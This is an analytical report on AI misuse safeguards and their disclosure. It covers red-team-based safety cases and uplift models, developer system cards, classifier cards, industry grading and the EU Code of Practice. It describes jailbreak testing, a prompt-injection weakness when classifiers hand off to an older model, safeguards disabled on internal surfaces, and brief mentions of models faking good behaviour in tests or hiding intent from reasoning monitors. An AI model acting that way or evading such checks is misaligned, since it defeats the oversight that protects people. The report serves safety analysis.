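Most of the work goes into C2, which begins with a test. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. The people building the safeguards don't see these requests. The developer then pays a red team to attack the system and try to get the requests answered. The red team can rephrase or split up requests, take them in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.

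Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer handles them separately. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their scores. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given amount of effort, and the developer combines these curves into a single trend.

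C2 then depends on three further claims. The developer must correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold (C2.1). Its evaluations must not understate the risk over the next month (C2.2). And the current estimate must be below the threshold (C2.3).

C2.2 has four parts. The main test (C2.2.1), the estimates for safeguards tested separately (C2.2.2), and the model that converts test results into risk (C2.2.3) must all be conservative. The developer must also have an upper limit on how fast the risk would grow if all the safeguards suddenly failed (C2.2.4).

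The main test is conservative only if the requests are representative (C2.2.1.2), the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in deployment (C2.2.1.3), the testers are more capable than typical novices (C2.2.1.4), and the model behaves as it would in real use (C2.2.1.5).

### From hours of effort to risk

A red-team result such as "60 days to evade the safeguards" does not by itself show whether the risk is acceptable. That depends on how many people would give up. Clymer and colleagues therefore use an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds compared with not deploying it. Its symbols are:

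- t, the time that someone spends on an attempt, and f_T(t), the probability density showing how common each length of attempt is
- a, the expected number of attempts, here per year
- D, the expected damage from one successful attempt
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no assistant, with an assistant without safeguards, and with an assistant that has them
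- r, the number of harmful requests answered so far
- Q, the number of such requests that a novice makes per day when nothing gets in the way
- E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, which varies from one attacker to another

The risk with the safeguarded assistant, R_post, and the risk with no assistant, R_none, are

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

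where each integral runs over all lengths of attempt from zero upwards. The uplift is U = R_post − R_none.

At least one copy of the paper has p_pre instead of p_none in the second formula. This looks like a mistake, because the paper defines R_none as the risk when nobody deploys an assistant. With p_pre, the formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unprotected one, and the uplift could never be above zero, however poor the safeguards were.

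The red-team result enters through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker gets r answers in r/Q days and by then has a certain chance of success. With safeguards, reaching the same chance takes r/Q + E(r) days. In this model, safeguards only delay the answers, without making them worse.

Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and can ask for 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 300/10 = 30 days. If evading the safeguards for 300 requests takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days in total.

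How much that helps depends on how patient attackers are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year and that a success kills 1,000 people on average. Without any assistant, it takes 300 days to reach the point where success becomes possible, and anyone who reaches it has a 5% chance of succeeding.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of attempts that last that long | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year |
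|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.1 | 100 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.5 | 500 |

The uplift is 90 deaths a year with the safeguards and 490 without them. Whether 90 is acceptable depends on the threshold in C0, which the model does not set.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of the assumptions are that the assistant affects the risk only through time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is generally better than having no model.

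### A surface where the safeguard does not run

On a surface where the safeguards are off, an attacker has nothing to evade, so E(r) is zero and the equation becomes p_post(r/Q) = p_pre(r/Q). The attacker in the example then needs 30 days, the same as without safeguards, instead of 90.

If only some of the safeguards are off, E(r) falls to the time that the remaining ones add. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the correct value would have been lower than on the public product, but probably above zero because the models' refusal training still applied. It could have been zero for any model without that training.

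The paper uses one value of E(r) for the whole deployment, but the attempts can be split by surface. If 2 of the 20 yearly attempts go through a platform without safeguards, those 2 lead to 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 expected deaths, and the other 18 lead to 18 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 90. Subtracting the 10 deaths expected without any assistant gives an uplift of 130, which is 44% higher than if all 20 attempts had faced safeguards.

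A weakness in a safeguard lowers the measured E(r), so testers who attack the public product for long enough may find it. A surface where the safeguards are switched off does not change the measurement, because the testers attack a system with its safeguards on.

The failing claim is C2.2.1.3, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. The example case supports it by comparing the test and deployment settings, which differ only in how often the developer updates the model and classifiers to block newly found jailbreaks. A real developer could make that comparison for every surface, but would first need a complete list of surfaces.

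C3 has a similar problem. It relies partly on evidence that nobody outside the company seems both willing and able to remove the safeguards. On the contractor platforms, an internal software flag had turned the classifiers off, so no outsider needed to remove them.

### What the example leaves out

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their case. The table lists the main ones, the claims they affect, and suggested ways to show them in a GSN diagram.

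| Left out | Claim affected | Why | A way to record it in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers above the novice level | C1 | A novice is an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. | Context on C0 |
| Harms that need few requests | C2.2.3 | The model assumes that success takes at least two weeks. | Assumption on C2.2.3 |
| Harms faster than the one-month response | C2.1 and C2.2.4 | The developer would act too late. | Assumption on C2.1 |
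| Openly released weights | C2.1 and C3 | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. | Context on C0 |

The first limit shows how easily a condition can drop out of an argument. C1 mentions novices in the paper's outline of the case, but in the full version it names the route to harm and not the people using it. The restriction is still in the paper's definition of an "attempt", which must involve a novice. A reader who saw only the full version's claims could think C1 also covered trained teams.

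That would matter for a model such as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks could probably speed up expert teams. The novice version of C1 would not be enough for such a model, so its developer would need either a separate argument about expert teams or a top claim that explicitly excludes them.

The uplift model handles small numbers of requests poorly because the paper counts an effort as an attempt only after two weeks. Suppose an attacker needs five answers and can get past the safeguards in two days. At 10 requests a day, the attacker would finish in two and a half days and not appear in the estimate. Clymer and colleagues also note that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing an especially easy task instead, since attackers who can't manage that one probably can't manage the others.

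A simulation with example values supports the one-month limit. In it, a universal jailbreak appears and all the safeguards stop working. The risk then takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the answers, so a response within one month is quick enough. One month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

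The safety case covers only safeguards on an assistant that people reach through an API, so it does not apply to openly released weights. The paper mentions a different kind of argument for open models, that they might make society more resilient and so offset their danger, but does not develop it.

Some exclusions appear among the claims, with reasons. To show that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, the safety case argues that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own, and that current models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Both were judgements about the models of early 2025, so they should be dated, just as a list of surfaces should be.

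By contrast, harms that need few requests and harms that happen quickly appear as open problems in the paper's discussion, outside the claims. A decision-maker who received only the diagram would not learn that the method struggles with these harms. If they were recorded as defeaters, someone would have to answer or accept them.

The case also has eleven claims at its lowest level, counting C1 and C3. If they were independent and a developer were 99% sure of each, the method that Barrett and colleagues used would give about 90% confidence in C0.

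### A criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on the safety of AI and other critical systems at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. People usually argue for safety cases in AI because they have served other industries well. The three researchers argue that this record does not support using safety cases in AI if AI researchers leave out those industries' methods.

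In established practice, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that much of the AI work, including the Clymer paper, deals only with deployment or includes little about development. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

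Feakins and colleagues also have more specific objections. In a published template for cyberattack risks, one claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. An influential 2024 paper proposed turning safety arguments into hard standards, although safety cases were meant to allow flexible arguments for each system. The same paper suggested reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them.

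The complaint about timing is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, reacts within a month and restricts access if necessary. They describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", which answers the complaint for the period after release. Feakins and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AI safety cases include monitoring after deployment, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the earlier stages.

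The criticism is sound as it applies to development. Clymer and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and removing dangerous knowledge after training, only in an appendix. Apart from refusal training, the safeguards in their main case act around the model or on its users. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge lacks it in every product that uses the model, while a classifier is not carried along when the weights are copied, so a case built mostly on classifiers will have more gaps to list.

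Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log and a "risk owner", both of which would help with the listing. The log tracks known dangers and can assign someone to deal with each. The risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Either would make a named person responsible for keeping a boundary statement correct, which the diagrams do not do.

Their own brief example shows how easily a safety case can leave out the remaining risk. In it, a model has learned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer trains it with human feedback to avoid harmful answers, then adds another kind of safety training because the first is imperfect. At the end, the risk that the owner may choose to accept is a side effect of the training, which has made the model more inclined to flatter its users. The example does not record who might still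 get help with a weapon, or on which surface.

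## What developers publish about the limits of their safeguards

A reader can put five questions to any document about an AI safeguard:

- Which threats does the safeguard address?
- Which threats has the developer left out?
- On which surfaces is the safeguard off?
- Under which conditions has nobody tested it?
- What would change the developer's conclusion?

The table below applies these questions to three documents. The first is Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2. The second is the list of what Anthropic requires in its own risk reports, from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. The third, which OpenAI (2026) published in November, is unusual because it is devoted to one safeguard, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

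| Question | Fable 5.1 system card | Required contents of Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's classifier card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats addressed | Yes, for the cybersecurity classifiers | By threat model, not by safeguard | Abuse images that nobody has identified before, including AI-generated ones |
| Threats excluded | Some, such as people looking for flaws in source code | Only the criteria for choosing threat models | Images already on record, which other tools match |
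| Surfaces where it is off | Mythos 5.1, subject by subject, in inconsistent wording | No explicit requirement | Depends on who installs it |
| Conditions not tested | Seven, for one automated audit | No explicit requirement | Video, for example |
| What would change the conclusion | Two claims flagged as having less evidence | A much more capable or riskier model | Results on real traffic, which may differ from the test results |

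### Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1

Anthropic tests its models' behaviour partly with an automated audit, in which another AI model runs simulated tasks and an AI model grades what happens. The Fable 5.1 card lists seven things the audit's tasks lack: full realism, a realistic simulated computer, very long tasks, several AI agents working together, behaviour that varies by language, the later effects of a jailbreak, and tasks that are impossible to complete.

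A customer planning to run a team of agents for days at a time can see from that list that the audit gives little evidence about such use. But the list omits one limit of the whole method. Claude Mythos 5 both ran and graded the conversations, so the audit may miss faults that Anthropic's models share.

Anthropic also reports that it found no "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. A jailbreak counts as critical only if it greatly increases what an attacker can do, works across many tasks, is easy to turn into real harm, and is easy to discover. The statement would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak that met three of these four conditions. Readers who want to know what the safeguards leave uncovered would need to be told about any such jailbreak, at least in general terms.

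The card reports some results separately for the app and the API. In longer test conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses fell from 92% for Fable 5 to 89% for Fable 5.1 in the app, and from 94% to 73% on the API. A single average would have hidden that most of the decline was on the API. This report counts these results as weaknesses because the model is supposed to refuse in both places.

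Fable 5.1's classifiers can weaken its protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Fable 5.1 resists these attacks well, but when a classifier triggers, an older model that resists them less well takes over. In one set of tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded against the substitute model. In another, in which the model used a web browser, 21 of the 29 successful attacks did.

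A statement about Fable's resistance to prompt injection should exclude the exchanges that the classifiers hand over to an older model. This gap would be hard to spot if each safeguard's performance were described separately, since the classifier and Fable both worked as intended. A careful reader can work it out from the numbers in the card.

### What Anthropic's risk reports must contain

Under Anthropic's policy, each risk report has a factual part and an analytical part. The factual part must give:

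- the criteria for choosing which threat models to assess
- the threat models themselves
- evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, including test results
- the safeguards in place for each model on a given date, with a discussion of how effective they are
- anything else that matters to the analysis

The date can be no more than 30 days before publication. In the analytical part, Anthropic must assess the remaining risk for each threat model and the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and describe how it plans to monitor and reduce it.

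The policy requires a report to describe each model's safeguards and the remaining risk from each threat, but not which threats and surfaces each safeguard leaves uncovered. A report could briefly address both requirements with two sentences: "Our biology classifier blocked 99% of harmful requests in testing. The remaining risk from novices is very low." Anthropic could have written them in good faith while the classifier was off on its contractor platforms.

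The policy requires a risk report to cover at least four threat models: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with developing new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The list omits cyberattacks, even though Fable has classifiers specifically for them. Anthropic can still analyse cyber risk in a risk report, and its system cards cover the subject at length, but the policy does not require it to estimate the risk that remains once the cybersecurity classifiers are in place. The list also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which were part of the threat model in the company's 2025 safeguards report.

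A safety argument can also leave out some of the ways people access a model. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Access through a contractor platform arguably involves neither. Anthropic's policy discusses misuse by employees and contractors only at its threshold for automated research, which is meant for far more capable models. A developer could therefore follow the weapons recommendation in full without examining its contractor platforms.

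The policy discloses one gap, which is that some trusted users are exempt from classifiers. It doesn't specify how many users are exempt or from which classifiers.

Anthropic also promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguard descriptions in its risk reports, or else to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations, including temporary ones. This could make the reports more useful over time, and the commitment is stronger when the descriptions are more exact. Suppose Anthropic wrote in a report that "the biology classifier runs on every surface except two internal tools". Switching it off on a third tool would then be a deviation, and Anthropic would have to consider whether to report it. The same change might not contradict the report if Anthropic had written only "we use biology classifiers".

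Reporting might still be slow. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers depend on the model, so if staff found that a safeguard had been off somewhere for months, the policy would generally let the company wait for the next regular report, which could be half a year away.

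Other developers' frameworks seem to follow the same general process. According to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold typically applies safeguards, evaluates their effectiveness and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The process the Forum describes has no separate step for listing what each safeguard leaves uncovered, although a company may do this as part of the evaluation. Some developers and outside researchers, including Clymer and colleagues, have also begun to build models that turn safeguard test results into estimates of residual risk.

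### OpenAI's GPT-6 cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, which the company released on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two risk levels, and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It also rates Astra High for AI self-improvement. The case for releasing models with these ratings depends heavily on safeguards.

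*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card in order. The card has a section on internal deployment and a long part on safeguards, which begins with threat modelling and then covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, and real-time safeguards. This order is sensible because the reader learns about the attackers before the defences. However, the card organises its threat modelling by type of harm, with separate sections for biological and chemical threats and for AI self-improvement. One threat model may therefore have to serve for several safeguards, and the reader has to match them up.

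Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentary on most major system cards, remarks that a lot of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks just as one would expect, so he skips it. Even a reader as practised as he is could easily miss a one-line exclusion in the middle of such material.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous flagship, mostly details how the model performs in tests and says much less about where its safeguards run. The chapter on monitorability, or how well overseers can detect misbehaviour in the model, takes up about 28 pages. The chapter on internal deployment fits on a single page, along with the start of the next chapter. That length proves little about the chapter's quality, since a page is plenty of room to list internal surfaces and the safeguards on each.

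Before that release, OpenAI wrote about an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later testing, the company believed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This implies that the system involved did not have all of those safeguards, which is helpful to know but raises the question of which other systems lacked them. OpenAI also described stronger safeguards for Astra, including monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first.

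The clearest evidence about individual safeguards on GPT-6.2 comes from outside OpenAI. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. One had no biological classifiers, another, which OpenAI never released, also lacked the safety training, and the rest had all the production safeguards. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that every version with production safeguards refused all its requests for help with evading biological screening. But an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way.

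SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version of the model, which refused every request on that test even with the classifiers off. Anyone testing only the finished product would have seen perfect results before and after the fix. To judge the danger, OpenAI would have needed to know about the weakness in the model's own refusals and where the model ran without classifiers, because the weakness would have mattered only there.

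### A card for a single safeguard

OpenAI's card for its image classifier is the closest published example of a boundary statement. Companies that host images already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Newly made images have no fingerprint on record, so a classifier has to estimate whether they show abuse. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that receives reports of such material.

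The card covers the training data, definitions, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the card gives results for both photographs and AI-generated images, broken down by age, race and sex. The card acknowledges that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

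The two most important measures are recall, the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises recall but lowers precision. The card gives details of this trade-off so that each organisation can choose its own threshold.

A classifier's precision in a test can differ greatly from its precision in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 85% of abusive images and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. In a test set of 500 abusive and 500 harmless images, it flags 425 abusive images and 5 harmless ones, so its precision is 425/430, or about 99%. Now suppose that a service runs the same classifier on a million uploads, of which 100 are abusive. It flags 85 abusive images and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 85/10,084, or less than 1%. The service would need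 enough staff to review about 10,000 images to find the 85 abusive ones.

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a difference in recall between racial groups. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups reported. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

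Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the difference, and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They find the model card's sections on evaluation and limitations especially valuable because these include problems that affect the whole field, such as the lack of common standards. They also point out that the breakdown is imperfect because American racial categories don't measure how people look. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs are any better. A classifier trained on other data, such as the British police database of abuse images, would probably have different gaps.

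These reviewers are well informed but have some stake in the matter. One reviewer, Camille François, works at ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI to connect its tool Coop to the classifier in time for the classifier's launch. Another, Margaret Mitchell, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed model cards. The reviewers had publicly called for such cards earlier in the year, which gives them a reason to celebrate the first one, though it doesn't affect the figures.

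Buyers also need a common test because the launch figures can't be compared with one another. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists results from three early partners. One confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material. Another found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The third reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The first figure measures precision, the second depends partly on the company's rules for banning people, and the third measures recall for one kind of image. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarking, which would help.

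OpenAI's own comparison is easier to interpret. The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find about the same number. The share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

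This card may be so specific partly because other organisations will install the classifier themselves. They need to know its limits to set a threshold, hire reviewers and decide what to do about video. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has to make such decisions about the biology classifiers on Fable or GPT-6.2. The card can't include a list of surfaces, because OpenAI doesn't control where other organisations run the classifier. Each of them would have to write its own list.

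A document devoted to one safeguard can still omit what the safeguard doesn't cover. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly released model that sorts content according to a written policy, gives two specific limitations. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model, and the model can take a lot of time and computing power. Both limitations help a developer decide whether to use the model, but neither identifies a threat or condition that the model doesn't cover.

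### The known limits of each type of safeguard

Some limits come from how a type of safeguard works, so every developer that uses it faces them. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report lists many of these. The table sorts a selection of them by this reference's categories of limitation.

| Safeguard | Known limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. | Exclusion, for whatever the developer leaves in |
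| Removing knowledge after training | Modest further training may restore it. | Weakness |
| Specialised models with narrower abilities | It is unclear how well they keep the missing abilities from coming back. | Untested |
| Refusal training | It changes behaviour on the surface and leaves the underlying ability in place. | Weakness |
| Language models used as classifiers | Smaller, cheaper ones may be less accurate. | Weakness |
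| Probes, which read a model's internal activity | They generally need retraining for each new model. | Untested, until someone checks the new version |
| Fixed rules that scan the model's output | They can miss problems that depend on context. | Weakness |
| Human review | It is slow and hard to expand, and reviewers may see private data. | Exclusion, for whatever nobody reviews |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning | More sophisticated models may learn to hide harmful intent. | Weakness |
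| Monitoring of vetted users | It may be inappropriate for people who work with classified information. | Off on some surfaces |

Many of the entries are weaknesses that a developer could quantify by testing. The entry on vetted users is different because it describes a choice. The Forum suggests that developers might give these users access without detailed monitoring and rely on other controls. This is reasonable, but it leaves the users who may have the fewest restrictions without one safeguard. The developer would need to record the arrangement, because no test of the monitoring would reveal it.

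The Forum lists fewer limits for some safeguards than for others. It describes specific ways in which classifiers and refusal training fail. For releasing a model in stages and for sandboxing, which isolates a model from sensitive systems, it describes the benefits and hardly mentions limits. Its report doesn't cover organisational security, including protection of the weights. A developer that used the report as a checklist would therefore be much better prepared to write about its classifiers than about stolen weights.

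According to the Forum, test results depend on how closely the test resembles real use, so many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. Internal teams know the system well but may share the company's blind spots. The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, since separate tests identify which component is weak and combined tests can reveal problems that no component has alone. SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 concern a weak component, while the prompt-injection results for Fable 5.1 show a problem that no component has alone.

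The report, by design, can't describe the gaps in any particular company's safeguards. It covers how a classifier may fail in general, but only Anthropic can disclose that its own classifier is off for certain users.

### How the AI Safety Index grades disclosure

For a view of the other large developers, the broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas. These are the overall grades and those for the three areas closest to the five questions:

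| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is based on ten indicators, none of which is specifically about the threats or surfaces that a safeguard leaves uncovered. The indicators include whether the company publishes its system prompts and the behaviour it intends its models to have, whether it reports serious incidents to governments, and whether it has joined various voluntary commitments. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is more a matter of opinion than disclosure.

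The institute also sent the companies a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and three on internal deployment, where surfaces that lack safeguards are easy to overlook. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

The panel's comments are more helpful than the letters. Google DeepMind had updated its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, so the policy now covered at least one kind of surface beyond its public products. The panel still wanted measurable thresholds, an independent audit and a clear statement of who can stop a deployment. Meta had added detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, which is relevant to the first of the five questions. The panel also asked Meta for measurable thresholds and a way to audit its framework.

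A panel recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It also recommended removing the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews OpenAI's safeguards. An accurate list of gaps would be of limited use if leadership could overrule the people who wrote it without giving a reason.

xAI's framework has a more basic problem. The panel found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The company could describe the coverage of every safeguard perfectly, and its framework would still not require it to act on what it found.

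None of the three Chinese companies in the Index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had published a safety framework as of June 2026. The institute recommends that they each publish one, and recommends the same to the French developer Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received a D- for safety frameworks, largely because of Chinese regulation, according to the institute. The panel considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, and found that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than the other two about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

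These judgements cover whole companies and predate both GPT-6 cards and the Fable 5.1 card. They don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI lists the gaps in a particular classifier in its latest model card. To find out, someone would have to read each card and ask the five questions about each safeguard.

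## What laws and codes require

Companies have largely been free to decide how much to publish about the gaps in their safeguards. A European code comes closest to requiring a statement of what each safeguard leaves uncovered, but only a regulator receives the full document containing it. California and New York have passed laws that require companies to publish safety documents, but neither law specifically requires them to describe these gaps.

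### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. A company can meet those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the duties, confirms on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the chapter's opening pages, though, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

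A company that signs up must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. Measure 7.3 of the chapter requires the company to describe in the report all the safety mitigations it has implemented, how they meet the code's standard (which includes being robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks), and "their limitations". The measure's only example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour might make such behaviour harder to identify later.

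Companies don't have to describe the limitations of their security mitigations, such as protections for the weights. Each company must define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop, and explain how its measures meet that goal. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The chapter defines the latter as operations comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. A state's intelligence service could easily exceed that. If a company's goal doesn't mention states, the AI Office can infer that it excludes them.

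Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the invented biology classifier, one condition might be "someone other than our research staff and the 12 vetted laboratories can use the model without the classifier". Staff could check that against the company's server settings. But the measure applies to the justification as a whole, so a company might list only a new universal jailbreak and a big jump in the model's abilities, without mentioning where its safeguards are off.

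Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in how people use the model, a near miss, and any development suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The last example would plausibly cover the discovery that a classifier had been off on some platform for months. Under Anthropic's policy, such a discovery could generally wait for the next regular risk report.

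The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Its most capable models also need a fresh report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Only the six-monthly report helps with a gap that nobody has noticed, because preparing it gives staff another chance to notice the gap.

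Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and to any update within five business days of its approval. The company can't redact anything unless national security laws that apply to it require it. For an American company, these could include American laws, so the US government might have some influence over what the AI Office can read.

The full report can also arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim version. The interim version must contain the justification and the conditions that would invalidate it, but it need not describe the safeguards and their limitations. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the company tells the regulator what it considers the limits of its safeguards.

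The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Commitment 10 requires a company to publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but the commitment doesn't mention limitations. The company can also remove material that would make its safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. It could therefore give the AI Office a complete list of gaps and publish none of them. Separately, the company must keep a detailed description of its safety mitigations for at least ten years and provide it to the AI Office on request.

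### Whether "limitations" includes gaps

The chapter has a glossary, but "limitations" is not in it. The word could mean weaknesses, uncovered gaps or both.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the standard legal method of interpretation to Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The method starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, followed by the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. The same method gives a fairly clear answer for "limitations".

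The word "limitation" ordinarily covers both gaps and weaknesses, as developers' own documents show. The chapter's example of a limitation is a side effect rather than a gap or a weakness, because one safeguard does its job but makes another kind of protection harder. That suggests the drafters meant something broader than failure rates.

The surrounding text supports the same reading. Measure 4.1 requires a company to include a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in how well the company's safeguards work, such as safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". These examples include both weaknesses, such as a jailbreak that circumvents a classifier, and gaps, such as the one left when a software flag deactivates the classifier.

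Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions of a model that are on the market or in use, including how their safeguards differ. The glossary counts versions with different safeguards as different versions, and "use" includes use by the company itself. On that reading, the report must describe a version that runs without its classifiers on an internal tool or a contractor platform. This is arguably a firmer basis than the word "limitations" for requiring a list of surfaces.

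A company could instead argue that "limitations" in Measure 7.3 need only cover weaknesses, since Measure 7.1 already covers the places where safeguards differ. But then the report might never mention threats that the company excluded by design or conditions that it didn't test, because neither has to show up as a difference between versions.

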